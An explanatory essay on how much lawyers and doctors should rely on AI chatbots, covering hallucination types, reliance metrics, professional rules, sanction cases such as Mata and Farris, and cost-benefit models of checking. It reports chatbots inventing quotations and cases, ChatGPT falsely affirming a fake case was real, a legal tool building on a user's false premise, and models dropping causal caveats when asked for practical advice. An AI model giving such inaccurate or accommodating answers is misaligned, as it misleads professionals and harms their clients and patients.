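# When to Rely on AI Chatbots in Law and Medicine

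## What it means to trust a chatbot the right amount

An AI chatbot is a program that answers questions in ordinary language using a large language model. Developers train the model on large amounts of text to produce likely continuations, then train it further to answer questions. Lawyers use chatbots to find cases, summarize documents, and draft letters and court filings. Doctors use them to look up treatments and think through diagnoses. Some products, such as ChatGPT, serve the general public, while others serve one profession, such as Lexis+ AI for lawyers and OpenEvidence for clinicians. Their answers are often right but sometimes wrong, and a wrong answer usually reads just like a right one. Calibrated reliance means following the chatbot when it is right and rejecting its answer when it is wrong. This avoids the mistakes a user would make by following every answer, without giving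 up the chatbot's help.

Use has grown quickly in medicine. On October 15, 2026, JAMA published a study by Patel, Finlayson, Jena and colleagues of about 952,000 US physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who used OpenEvidence, which searches the medical literature and writes an answer with references. According to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*, monthly users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. About half of the queries concerned clinical decisions, mostly treatment and management, while diagnosis made up only 13.9%. Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026) reports that between 35% and 88% of questions, depending on the specialty, fell outside the clinician's own field. The share was highest in emergency medicine, which covers all kinds of conditions. Clinicians who ask about someone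 else's field have less knowledge of their own to check the answer against. The study counted questions but did not check the answers, and three of its authors work for OpenEvidence.

In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), over 80% of the 1,692 physicians who responded used some form of AI professionally, but much of that use was note-taking and other paperwork. Nearly 40% used it to summarize research and standards of care, up 26 percentage points from 2024.

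Surveys of lawyers give different figures for AI use depending on what they ask. Law360's *What Attorneys Really Think About AI* (2026) covers 506 attorneys who responded between November 2025 and January 2026. Seventy percent of those at law firms used AI at least once a week, and the share who used it three or more times a week had risen from 27% to 47% in a year. Bloomberg Law's *83% of Lawyers Use AI But Efficiency Gains Lag* (2026) bases its figure on a sample of more than 700. *A significant percentage of US law school grads rarely uses AI* (So, 2026) reports that, of 1,302 people surveyed who graduated from US law schools in 2022, 48% used AI frequently or occasionally at work, 30% rarely and 22% never. Including those who used it rarely, 78% of the graduates used AI at work, which is close to Bloomberg's figure. Together, the surveys suggest that most lawyers have tried AI, but they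 don't show how much lawyers rely on it.

### How a chatbot produces an answer

A language model writes its answer one fragment (a word or part of a word) at a time. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next fragment, selects one of the likelier ones, adds it to the text and repeats. The probabilities come from training, in which developers adjust billions of numerical settings until the model's predictions fit the training text. They then train the model further, partly on people's ratings of sample answers, to favor replies that people find useful.

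This basic procedure does not look anything up. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the consequence with a question about the year the US Supreme Court decided *Brown v. Board of Education*. Countless documents mention that case, so the likely continuation is also the true one. The training text may contain little or nothing about an obscure case, but the model can still produce a plausible year in the same kind of sentence. A fluent answer is evidence that the model was trained on a lot of prose about courts, but very weak evidence about the particular court in question. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, which removes some mistakes, but the reasoning comes from the same step-by-step prediction.

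The wording of a request also affects how much doubt the answer expresses. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, gave four models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.5, statistical findings too weak to establish cause and effect. The models pointed out this weakness in 91.7% to 100% of their responses when asked for an academic assessment, but in only 6.7% to 18.3% when asked for practical advice on the same findings. A one-sentence request to reconsider restored the caution in most cases. The scenarios concerned companies adopting AI, so the percentages do not apply to advice about clients or patients. Still, lawyers and doctors mostly want practical advice, and a missing caveat may reflect the phrasing of the question more than the strength of the evidence.

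In retrieval-augmented generation, the system first searches a collection of documents, such as court decisions or medical guidelines. It then gives the model the passages it found along with the question, and the model writes its answer from both. Magesh and colleagues compare this to an open-book exam. More elaborate versions repeat the search. Chanda, Wies and colleagues built one such system, CORA, for a dermatology experiment reported in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026). CORA checks whether the retrieved passages are sufficient and, if they are not, rewrites the query and searches again.

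How much retrieval helps depends on what the model could already do. Chanda and colleagues tested CORA on questions drawn from case reports published after the models' training ended. With retrieval, the small model Gemma 3 rose from 37.5% to 60.2% correct, and the stronger GPT-5 rose from 77.1% to 80.5%. On older exam-style questions, GPT-5 gained only 0.3 percentage points. The search found enough material within three rounds for fewer than half of the questions, and these comparisons cover only those.

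Retrieval does not guarantee that the system finds the right document or that the answer follows from it. Magesh and colleagues give several reasons why this is hard in law. Sometimes no single document settles a legal question, because the rule emerges from a line of decisions. A passage can closely resemble the question but come from the wrong state or decade. And if a special rule conflicts with a general one, the model may have been trained on so much text about the general rule that its answer follows that text instead of the retrieved passage. When the team asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it returned a real but unremarkable opinion by a different judge.

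So a chatbot's use of good sources is less reassuring than it sounds. Ben Long, a doctor in Corinth, Mississippi, who considers himself an AI skeptic, told The New York Times in 2026 that he took comfort in knowing that OpenEvidence relies only on high-quality, peer-reviewed information. He began by asking it factual questions and now regards it as "a consultant, a thought partner". Peer review provides some assurance about the papers, but nobody has reviewed the paragraph that the model writes about them.

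### The kinds of error

"Hallucination" is the usual word for a chatbot's false output, but companies have used it in different senses that suit them. Magesh and colleagues quote one Thomson Reuters executive who seemed to mean only invented cases and statutes, and another who meant any plausible but false response. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, which was accurate insofar as the links led to real documents. The researchers use a broader definition, counting an answer as a hallucination if it contains a false statement or wrongly cites a source as support. By that standard, the legal products they tested, all launched in late 2023 or early 2024, hallucinated on a substantial share of questions. It helps to sort these errors by what a reader must do to catch them.

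A fabricated citation refers to something that does not exist, such as an invented court case or a clinical trial that nobody ran. In 2023 a New York lawyer faced sanctions after he filed a brief with cases that ChatGPT had invented. Tools with retrieval seem much less prone to this because their references come from a database. *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties* (Lotan, Omar and colleagues, 2026) examined all 4,979 references that OpenEvidence returned to 150 prompts and confirmed none as fabricated. It did not examine whether the references supported the answers.

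A misgrounded answer cites a real source that does not support what it says. Magesh and colleagues give the example of a correct statement that the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage, followed by a citation to *Miranda v. Arizona*, which is about police interrogation. A medical answer would have the same fault if it recommended a cream for one form of rosacea and cited a trial in patients with another. In Chanda and colleagues' experiment, three physicians each judged CORA's references on 192 questions. For about a fifth of the questions, the majority found no reference that supported the answer. A reader who looks up a fabricated case can see at once that it does not exist. To catch a misgrounded answer, the reader has to open the source, understand it and compare it with the claim, which is why Magesh and colleagues consider such errors potentially more dangerous than invented sources.

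An answer can also be wrong, with or without a citation. One user's question to Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI wrongly assumed that Justice Ginsburg had not joined the Supreme Court's same-sex marriage decision. The tool accepted the mistake and added more false details. In medicine, *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test* (Jia, Omar and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark in which ChatGPT Health, a consumer assistant, rated 51.6% of true emergencies as less urgent than they were.

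Some chatbot errors are statements that used to be true. Lexis+ AI described the "undue burden" test for abortion restrictions as current law, although the Supreme Court had overruled it in 2022. It cited a real decision that was still in force and described the old test, so a quick check of the citation would have reassured a lawyer. Medical guidelines also go out of date. A chatbot that suggested daily aspirin to a healthy 65-year-old to prevent a first heart attack would be contradicting the US Preventive Services Task Force, which has recommended against this since 2022.

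Omission is the hardest to see, because every sentence may be true. A lawyer might get the general filing deadline without the exception that shortens it for claims against a city, or a doctor might get the right drug without the warning about kidney disease. In *Promise or Precaution*, clinicians in six countries searched OpenEvidence for 10 common conditions and rated the results. 88% were rated well for accuracy and 73% for comprehensiveness, though the study was small and exploratory, and the raters were its own authors. Error rates can exclude omissions altogether. Magesh and colleagues, for example, counted an answer as correct if what it contained was correct, even when it did not fully address the question.

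### Trust and reliance

Researchers distinguish trusting a chatbot from relying on it, though in everyday speech the two are the same. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party, and reliance as acting on that party's advice. Researchers measure trust by asking people about their attitude, and reliance by watching what they do with the advice.

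Trust and reliance are loosely connected. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants who said they would rely on the AI followed its recommendations more often. The correlation was 0.425, so stated reliance accounted for about 18% of the variation in behavior. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis (2026) note that a person may distrust a system and still have to rely on it. Something like this may be happening in law firms. In the Law360 survey, the share of frequent users who felt positive about AI fell from 73% to 51% between 2025 and 2026, while frequent use rose. Part of the drop could come from reluctant newcomers joining the group. Either way, asking lawyers how they feel about the tools would be a poor way to find out how much of their work depends on them.

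The question of how much to rely on a machine is older than chatbots. In 1997 the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley distinguished two mistakes people make with automation in settings such as aircraft cockpits. Misuse is depending on a machine they should question, and disuse is neglecting one that would help, as when an operator switches off an alarm after too many false alerts. In 2004 John Lee and Katrina See proposed calibration as the goal, meaning that a person's trust should match what the machine can do.

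A lawyer who correctly believes that a chatbot is right nine times in ten has well-calibrated trust, but she still doesn't know which answers to reject. Schemmer and colleagues (2023) therefore judged reliance by how people respond to each piece of advice, rather than by their trust in the system as a whole. Under their definition, which Raees and Papangelis adopt, people rely appropriately when they can tell right advice from wrong and act on the difference. Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting right advice.

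Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without weighing other evidence, is one cause of over-reliance. Okumura summarizes a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, which traced the bias to limited attention. People skip the independent check, especially when they are busy. Okumura adds two reasons to expect the problem with chatbots in particular. They explain each answer fluently, which makes it more credible, and they sound equally confident about every subject, including those the user has no way to check. References may reassure users in much the same way. *OpenEvidence* (2026), an article in French, reports that the editorial accompanying the JAMA study warned readers not to mistake a citation for validation.

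### Measuring reliance

Schemmer and colleagues' measure works as follows. A person answers a question alone, sees the AI's answer, and then gives a final answer. The researcher sets aside every question on which both were right or both were wrong at the start, and computes two ratios from the rest. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) concerns the questions on which the AI could have helped:

$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{\text{person switched to the AI's right answer}}{\text{person was first wrong, AI was right}}$$

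Relative self-reliance (RSR) concerns the questions on which the AI could have done harm:

$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\text{person kept the right answer}}{\text{person was first right, AI was wrong}}$$

A perfectly calibrated user would score 100% on both RAIR and RSR. A user who always defers to the chatbot would score 100% on RAIR and zero on RSR, and one who never defers would score the reverse.

An invented example shows what the ratios add. A doctor answers 100 questions, first alone and then with a chatbot:

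| Doctor's first answer | Chatbot's answer | Questions | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60 | 60 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | 15 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | 4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 0 |

Her RAIR is 15 out of 20, or 75%, and her RSR is 4 out of 10, or 40%. She got 70 questions right alone and 79 with the chatbot, a gain of 9 points. That gain is good for her patients on average, but a report that gave only the gain would leave out the 6 right answers she gave up.

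In general, if *a* is the percentage of questions on which only the AI is right at first, and *b* the percentage on which only the person is, then

$$\text{change in accuracy} = \text{RAIR} \times a - (1 - \text{RSR}) \times b$$

which here is 15 − 6 = 9. The formula makes clear that accuracy can improve without any improvement in judgment. If a better chatbot cut *b* from 10 to 2, the same doctor with the same weak RSR would lose about one right answer instead of six.

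In the same table, the chatbot alone was right on 80 questions and the doctor on 79, so the doctor would have scored one point higher by copying every answer. Raees and Papangelis would not call that appropriate reliance, because someone who accepts everything an accurate system says has not told its right answers from its wrong ones. A patient might reasonably prefer the higher score anyway. Much of the disagreement about supervision is over whether the score or the judgment matters more, and whether real professionals resemble the doctor in the table.

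For comparison, the 46 dermatology physicians in Chanda and colleagues' experiment, who saw answers from the open-weight model Llama-4 Scout, had a RAIR of 64.3% and an RSR of 64.6%. Over 736 decisions, they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones, raising their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. The RSR is based on only 48 decisions, so its true value could plausibly be from about 51% to 78%. Small samples like this are a common difficulty because a better AI makes fewer errors on which to test people's resistance.

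The two ratios should be reported separately because a change that improves one can worsen the other. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) describes an experiment in which explanations that included examples raised RAIR compared with explanations that only pointed to features of the case, but lowered RSR compared with no explanation. The examples made the advice more persuasive whether or not it was right.

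The measure has limits in professional work. It requires the person to give a first answer alone, and a lawyer who opens a chatbot at the start of a research task never forms one. It also requires answers that are plainly right or wrong, so it suits a multiple-choice diagnosis better than a memo that omits an exception. The research behind it was also done mostly on novices, who were the participants in 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed.

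People who accept these definitions still disagree about what a professional should do. Some think lawyers and doctors must check everything a chatbot gives them, because they are responsible for the result. Others think the amount of checking should depend on the task and the consequences of an error. Some argue that a good enough system should sometimes work without human review, since a reviewer can also change right answers to wrong ones. Many teachers think students should learn to do the work themselves before relying on a chatbot.

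## The view that a professional must check everything

The strictest view is that a lawyer or doctor who uses a chatbot must check everything it produces before a court, client or patient relies on it. Judges, bar associations and medical regulators hold versions of this view. They mostly describe it as an existing duty that also covers chatbots, since a lawyer who signs a brief has always been responsible for its contents, whoever did the research.

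Magistrate Judge Robert Numbers gave much of the reasoning for this view in the Eastern District of North Carolina's *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), after a government lawyer filed a brief with false quotations. Numbers held the lawyer responsible for the authorities it cited, "regardless of how they came to appear in the brief". He argued that accepting a failure to check as an excuse would give lawyers a reason to be careless and leave courts with no effective way to stop them. Responsibility can't shift to the chatbot, because it has no license that could be taken away.

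Numbers also pointed out that everyone else is badly placed to catch the errors. Some judges lack the time to look up every citation, and some clients can't afford to have their lawyer study every case the other side cites. If false authority gets past them, the wrong side may lose. Patients have even less protection, because no opposing doctor checks the chart for mistakes. The professional who used the chatbot knows which passages it wrote and has the training to judge them, so checking is usually easier for that person than for anyone who receives the work later.

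### The rules for lawyers

US states write their own rules of professional conduct, mostly following the Model Rules of the American Bar Association (ABA), a voluntary national body. In July 2024 the ABA's ethics committee published Formal Opinion 512, which explains how the Model Rules apply to generative AI. The opinion is advisory, but courts and state bars cite it.

Rule 1.1 requires competence, meaning the knowledge, skill, thoroughness and preparation that the work reasonably needs. An official comment adds that lawyers should keep up with the benefits and risks of relevant technology. A lawyer has to know that a language model can invent a quotation, though she doesn't have to understand in any depth how the model works.

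Rule 3.3, the duty of candor, bars a lawyer from knowingly making a false statement of fact or law to a court. A lawyer who honestly believed a false quotation was real may not have violated that rule, but once she learns the truth, she must correct the quotation if it is material. The ABA committee told lawyers to review the chatbot's analysis as well as its citations in anything that goes to a court, and to look for controlling cases the chatbot had left out.

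Rules 5.1 and 5.3 require supervising lawyers to make reasonable efforts to ensure that the lawyers under them (5.1) and any nonlawyers who help (5.3) work in line with the professional rules. In 2012 the ABA changed the title of Rule 5.3 from nonlawyer "assistants" to nonlawyer "assistance", which makes the rule easier to apply to software. A lawyer who has a paralegal run a chatbot is still responsible for its output.

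Under Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 11, the duty to check arises when a lawyer signs or files a paper in a federal civil case. By doing so, she certifies that, as far as she knows after a reasonable inquiry, her legal arguments have a basis in existing law or in a serious argument for changing it, and her factual claims have evidence behind them or probably will. A judge can penalize her if this is untrue. But the rule may not cover every AI error. In *Fivehouse*, the lawyer's legal arguments were valid even though the quotations supporting them were false, so Judge Numbers instead used the court's inherent power to punish abuse of its process.

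A literal rule to "check everything" is stricter than the ABA's guidance. Under Opinion 512, how much a lawyer must check depends on the tool and the task, and the duty is nearly absolute only for court filings.

More recent guidance has mostly restated the duty while the tools have become more autonomous. In May 2026, California updated its guidance to cover AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks on their own. According to Internet for Lawyers, lawyers there still cannot delegate legal judgment and must manually review any filing that AI generates. Colorado Lawyer's *The 2026 AI-Related Amendments to the Colorado Rules of Professional Conduct* quotes a new provision that technology's growing role "does not diminish a lawyer's responsibilities". National Law Review's *Alabama State Bar Issues AI Ethics Guidance for Lawyers* (2026) explains that the state's ethics opinion applies existing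 duties to chatbots and agents and creates no new ones. The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which its delegates approved on October 31, include a guideline on verifying AI-assisted work.

Some want the duty written into binding rules. A New York City Bar committee has called for a national framework within the Model Rules, according to Law360's *NYC Bar Committee Calls For Nationwide AI Rules Framework*. Florida's Supreme Court has already amended its court rules to require filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and that the citations are accurate, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

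An Oregon State Bar opinion from February 2026 is harder to reconcile with checking everything. NWSidebar's *New Oregon State Bar Opinion on Using AI Agents for Client Intake* (2026) describes it as a qualified yes to agents that interact autonomously with prospective clients. A lawyer can hardly read each message before such an agent sends it, so supervising the agent has to mean something other than approving every message in advance.

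### The rules for doctors

Medical regulators also place responsibility on the professional, but they are less specific about checking. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the US licensing boards, adopted guidance in April 2024 that makes physicians who choose to use AI responsible for responding appropriately to its recommendations. They should be able to give an evidence-based reason for following a recommendation, and should document why if they depart from it. Following a recommendation without corroboration may fall below the standard of care. Being asked to justify disagreement as well as agreement could push busy doctors toward accepting what the AI recommends.

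Britain's General Medical Council likewise holds doctors responsible for the decisions they make with AI. Texas has come closer to requiring professionals to check everything. Since September 2025, state law has required practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to tell patients that they use it and to follow Texas Medical Board standards in reviewing the records it creates.

Checking is also different in medicine. A lawyer can open a case to see whether a quotation is there, but a doctor who looks up a guideline must still decide whether it fits her patient, which she can't settle by consulting a document.

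### United States v. Farris

The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied the lawyers' duties in detail in *United States v. Farris* on April 3, 2026. John Farris had pleaded guilty in Kentucky, and the trial judge applied a sentencing enhancement for his leadership role in drug trafficking. Steven Howe, his court-appointed lawyer, filed two briefs challenging the enhancement.

The judges first became suspicious when they saw the main brief's file name, "CoCounsel Skill Results". CoCounsel is the AI platform of Westlaw, one of the two big legal research services. The judges then found three quotations that did not appear in the sources Howe cited, or in any relevant authority that they could find. The sources were real: the official commentary on the sentencing guidelines and two earlier Sixth Circuit decisions, *Washington* and *Anthony*.

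The main brief also misdescribed both decisions. It said the court had reversed a leadership enhancement in *Washington*, when the court had upheld it. In *Anthony*, the court did rule for the defendant, but on a narrow counting question that had nothing to do with Farris. That defendant had also conceded that he supervised others.

When the court demanded an explanation, Howe said a staff member had uploaded trial court documents to CoCounsel to produce a first draft. He had then worked in the same file for six hours, and he repeated the process for the reply brief. He had not used CoCounsel for an appeal before, and he had no disciplinary record in a 40-year career. He admitted he had not adequately checked the draft.

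The judges did not accept Howe's unfamiliarity with the program as an excuse. They wrote that lawyers should know how a tool can go wrong, even when a trusted company sells it. Citing Rule 5.3, they held that Howe fell short of his obligations by leaving "staff" to supervise the AI's work. They also held that he was not absolved by the fact that the cases existed, because lawyers must "carefully examine the accuracy of every citation they present to this Court".

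They gave him credit for his candor but removed him from the case and denied him payment for the appeal. They also referred him to their chief judge for possible discipline and sent the opinion to the Kentucky bar. Farris, who was not to blame for this, had to wait for a new lawyer to write new briefs.

### From Mata to State v. Smith

The line of cases began with *Mata v. Avianca* in June 2023, when Judge P. Kevin Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. Castel saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool, but held that lawyers must ensure their filings are accurate. One of the lawyers had tried to check a case by asking ChatGPT whether it was real, and ChatGPT answered that it was, but verification requires a source independent of the chatbot.

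In June 2025, the High Court in England considered two cases together. In *Ayinde*, a barrister had cited five nonexistent cases in a housing dispute. She denied using AI, but the judges concluded that she had either used it or included fake citations deliberately. In *Al-Haroun*, a solicitor had relied on legal research by his client that included 18 nonexistent cases. The court referred the lawyers to their regulators and warned that misusing AI could lead to contempt proceedings. It also told the profession's leaders to take practical steps, because guidance alone was not enough.

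The Fifth Circuit, another US appeals court, once considered making lawyers certify either that they had used no AI or that a human had checked its output. It dropped the idea after many commenters argued that existing rules already required accuracy. In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, Chief Judge Jennifer Walker Elrod (2026) applied those rules to Heather Hersh, whose reply brief contained 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements. Hersh blamed "publicly available versions of the cases", so the judges searched the free databases she named and found none of the quotations. They fined her $2,500, and Elrod wrote that ignorance of AI's risks was no longer an excuse, if it ever had been.

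*Fivehouse* went further in May 2026 by treating a failure to check as knowing misconduct. Rudy Renfer, an assistant US attorney, first told the court that he had filed an unfinished draft by mistake. He admitted only under oath, as Numbers went through the errors with him, that he had saved another document over his draft, panicked and used AI to catch up, even though the deadline was more than a week away.

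Renfer said he had meant to check the quotations. Judge Numbers replied that Renfer had deliberately used the tool and deliberately filed the result, at a time when anyone could foresee that it might invent authorities. The judge also counted Renfer's evasiveness against him, but limited the penalty to a public reprimand because Renfer had already lost his job.

The duty to check covers facts as well as law. In September 2026, New Mexico's Supreme Court held a lawyer in contempt over a murder appeal brief that contained false testimony from witnesses who did not exist (Scarcella, 2026, *ChatGPT invented fake police testimony in murder appeal*). The lawyer needed to read the trial record to catch this, because no case database would have helped.

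The Ohio Supreme Court imposed the heaviest penalty on November 24, 2026, when it indefinitely suspended attorney Arleesha Wilson. According to Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026), a federal judge had asked her for copies of four cases that did not exist. She sent 1,395 pages of other cases, and at the hearing she at first refused to admit the truth. But the complaint against her covered five client matters, including a roofing dispute she mishandled that led to a $625,000 malpractice judgment, so her suspension is not a guide to the usual penalty for unchecked AI use.

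Nebraska's decision in *State v. Smith* on December 4 suggests that the doctrine extends beyond AI. A lawyer admitted that her criminal appeal brief cited two fictitious cases but said that no generative AI had written that section. According to Newsroom America's *The Cat Anomaly #22* (2026), the court never established where the citations came from. The court struck the citations and the related arguments, referred her to its disciplinary counsel, and held that lawyers must verify their citations whether or not they use AI.

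### Whether blame leads to checking

These decisions settle who answers for an error. They don't show that checking catches errors, or that people will do it.

There is good reason to think that checking catches fabricated citations and quotations. Judges and opposing lawyers found the false material in these cases largely by looking up the sources. Howe, however, evidently spent his six hours adding to the draft, and a lawyer can work all day on a brief's prose without comparing one quotation with its source. If a rule had required him to "review" the work, he could easily have believed he had followed it.

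Court opinions are also a poor guide to how often checking fails, because they cover only the errors that someone noticed. If a lawyer missed an exception to a deadline and nobody caught it, no court will have written about it. The UNC Law Library piece makes this point about its own survey of the cases.

Another worry is that some lawyers may be unable to follow the rule. Walter (2026) says in *AI policy your bar association wrote is for BigLaw* that the bar guidance is generally sound but assumes resources that most practices lack. A large firm can form a committee to vet products and write policies, while a lawyer practicing alone has to do both herself. Thorough checking also uses up some of the time that the chatbot saved.

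The argument also overlooks that professionals already answer for many things they do not personally check. A lawyer quotes a decision from Westlaw without comparing it with the court's original, and a doctor acts on a blood test without rerunning it, because those sources are rarely wrong. (They do sometimes fail. When Castel attached one of ChatGPT's invented cases to his *Mata* opinion as a warning, both Westlaw and Lexis briefly reproduced its text with working links, according to the UNC Law Library.) Chatbots might one day be reliable enough to treat the same way. Defenders of universal checking can answer that they aren't yet, and *Farris* is a good example, but that answer will weaken if the tools' error rates fall. The defenders would still be right that somebody must be accountable, but that can be achieved by penalizing lawyers for mistakes and letting them choose how to avoid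 them.

### Whether sanctions change conduct

Defenders reply that penalties lead professionals to check the work they would be blamed for. The stated purpose of sanctions under Rule 11 is deterrence, and Numbers argued in *Fivehouse* that judges will have to impose harsher penalties than reprimands until lawyers reliably verify AI output.

There is some evidence of an effect. After Numbers ordered Renfer's office to explain itself, the US attorney sent his staff a memo telling them to "personally verify each quote or proposition with your eyes" and requiring two courses on professional conduct. The memo shows that the office changed its instructions, but it would take an audit of later briefs to show that the quotations became more accurate. Judges also reward honesty, which gives lawyers a reason to recheck what they have already filed. A federal public defender who reported invented cases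 in her own memorandum was able to file a corrected version, and Elrod wrote that Hersh would probably have faced a lighter penalty had she been more forthcoming.

Other evidence points the other way. A court had already sanctioned Hersh, without fining her, for reckless conduct in a different case in June 2025, and her firm had assured that court that it was reinforcing its standards. She filed the *Fletcher* brief about three months later. Wilson agreed to pay her $7,500 federal penalty at $250 a month and had paid nothing by her disciplinary hearing. The New Mexico lawyer's fine was $5,000, the same as in *Mata* three years earlier. Elrod said the problem was "getting worse", and the number of known cases has kept rising since.

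However, a rising count doesn't prove that sanctions fail. Lawyers use AI far more than they did in 2023, and judges now know what to look for, so errors per brief could be falling while the total grows. Elrod observed that the errors are now often false quotations from real cases, whereas they used to be wholly invented cases. Perhaps lawyers have learned to confirm that a case exists but don't check what it says. Better search tools would produce the same pattern without any change in lawyers' habits.

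To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare similar courts with harsher and milder penalties, or audit a random sample of briefs over time. Better records would help, and Roberts, in *Spread of AI Hallucinations Drives Need for Sanctions Reporting*, proposes that federal courts report their AI-related sanctions, as Congress already requires for some bankruptcy data.

Research on crime suggests that the chance of getting caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment, as the criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded in a 2013 review. If lawyers respond similarly, having more people check each brief could be a stronger deterrent than larger fines. Virginia is considering a similar approach. The Virginia State Bar's *VSB Seeks Comment on Proposed Legal Ethics Opinion 1902* (2026) describes a draft opinion on whether lawyers must point out misstatements in an opponent's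 filing, and when they must report the opponent for discipline.

Source checks by an opponent could only help where there is an opponent. Nobody plays that role for a letter of advice or a treatment plan, and the client or patient who receives it may never learn of any errors in it.

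## The view that checking should depend on the task and the stakes

A lawyer who checks every sentence of a chatbot's draft as if it were going to court may spend as long as she would have spent writing it herself. Magesh and colleagues describe a dilemma in which lawyers either verify every proposition and citation by hand and lose much of the promised efficiency, or check less without knowing what they are risking. Supporters of proportionate checking think lawyers should check closely where an error could do serious damage and lightly where it couldn't.

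Professionals already adjust how closely they check work to the task and the stakes. Many hospitals have a second nurse check a dose of insulin or chemotherapy, but not a dose of acetaminophen. A law partner reads a junior lawyer's merger agreement line by line but skims the cover email.

The ABA's 2024 ethics opinion takes the same approach to chatbots, except in court filings. The American Medical Association (AMA) wants oversight of health care AI to be "proportionate" to the harm the AI might cause. Mount Sinai's *MSHS AI Implementation and Use Policy* (2025), which covers a large New York hospital system, requires staff to validate AI output "in some cases" before relying on it. Clinicians must always review AI-assisted entries in patient records for accuracy and completeness before signing them.

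David Simon, a partner at the law firm Foley & Lardner, worries about too much caution as well as too little. In *The GenAI governance gap* (2026), he argues that firms that unduly restrict low-risk uses, such as finding every warranty in a merger agreement, are "leaving value on the table". He would require only "modest verification controls" for such uses, but would never let a lawyer delegate to AI the decision about what a case is worth.

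A uniform duty to verify can also be too vague to follow. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a lawyer filed hallucinated material even though their firm's written policy required independent verification of AI output. James Williams, who works for New York's courts, blames the policy in *From Process to Evidence* (2026) for not specifying how much checking that tool and task needed. He may be right, but a lawyer who ignores a short policy might also ignore a detailed one.

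### When a check pays for itself

The argument for proportionate checking is at heart a comparison of expected costs, which depend on five quantities:

- *p* is the chance that the chatbot's answer contains a material error
- *d* is the chance that the check catches it
- *L* is the loss if the error gets through
- *c* is the cost of the check
- *s* is the value of the labor the chatbot saves

A check prevents a loss of *L* only when there is an error and the check catches it, so it is worth doing if

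$$p \times d \times L > c$$

Even a worthwhile check misses some errors. Using the chatbot with a check beats doing the work by hand if the labor saved exceeds the cost of the check plus the expected loss from what it misses:

$$s > c + p \times (1 - d) \times L$$

Suppose a lawyer has a chatbot draft a memo on whether a client can still sue a supplier. The draft saves $1,200 of her time and takes $600 of it to check. There is a 20% chance of a material error, which would cost $20,000 if it got through. (All of these figures are invented.)

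| Check | Labor saved | Cost of check | Expected loss from missed errors | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90% of errors | $1,200 | $600 | $400 | $200 gain |
| Catches 70% of errors | $1,200 | $600 | $1,200 | $600 loss |
| None | $1,200 | $0 | $4,000 | $2,800 loss |

The lawyer breaks even on using the chatbot if she catches 85% of its errors. At 70%, checking is still well worth it, since it prevents $2,800 of expected losses for $600, but she would do better to write the memo herself. She could follow a rule to check whatever the chatbot writes and still miss this better option.

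Williams lists five options for a lawyer when checking an AI tool's output is expensive. The lawyer can turn down the task, do it without the tool, use the tool only for the parts she can check, check everything despite the expense, or check what she can and accept responsibility for the rest. Some of these options may leave her liable.

The calculation leaves out the cost of fixing errors. With the better check, the lawyer catches an error in 18% of memos. If she has to redo those memos by hand, she loses an average of $216 in saved labor per memo, more than her $200 gain. The calculation also leaves out errors in her own work. If 5% of the memos she writes alone contained an equally costly error, working alone would have an expected loss of $1,000 per memo, and using the chatbot with the weaker check would leave her $400 better off than working alone.

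In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) develop a fuller version of this view, in which workers choose how much to delegate and how hard to check. They prove that a very small difference in checking skill can change a worker's best choice from doing the task by hand to delegating it. They assume workers are perfectly rational, so the result doesn't depend on laziness or automation bias. If two lawyers are nearly equal in skill, one could be right to delegate a task and the other right to do it by hand, which makes it hard for a firm to set one rule for everyone.

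Huang and colleagues also separate the worker's loss from the institution's. Suppose the lawyer in the example would bear only $2,000 of the $20,000 loss, and the client the rest. The better check is then worth $360 to her and costs $600, so she gains by skipping it, but she and the client together lose $2,800. *AI Debt* (2026) describes the same problem in practice, where judges, clients and colleagues bear the consequences of AI work that someone else did not check properly. Sanctions put some of the loss back on the person who should have checked. According to *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026), lawyers now check AI-generated briefs because failing to check costs them more than checking. The court cases in the previous section show that some lawyers still don't check, but this incentive gives supporters of proportionate checking a good reason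 to want sanctions too.

### When the loss falls on a patient

Now suppose that doctors ask a chatbot how to adjust the dose of a blood thinner for patients with kidney disease who take other drugs. Each answer saves five minutes, and checking it against the drug's official label takes two. The chatbot gets the dose wrong 2% of the time, the check catches 95% of those errors, and one wrong dose in 20 causes a serious bleed. (These figures are invented too.)

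For 1,000 questions, the check takes about 33 hours and stops 19 of the 20 wrong doses, which prevents about one serious bleed. If a doctor's time costs $200 an hour and treating a bleed costs $50,000, the check costs about $6,700 and avoids about $47,500 in treatment. Even with the checking, the doctors save 50 hours overall.

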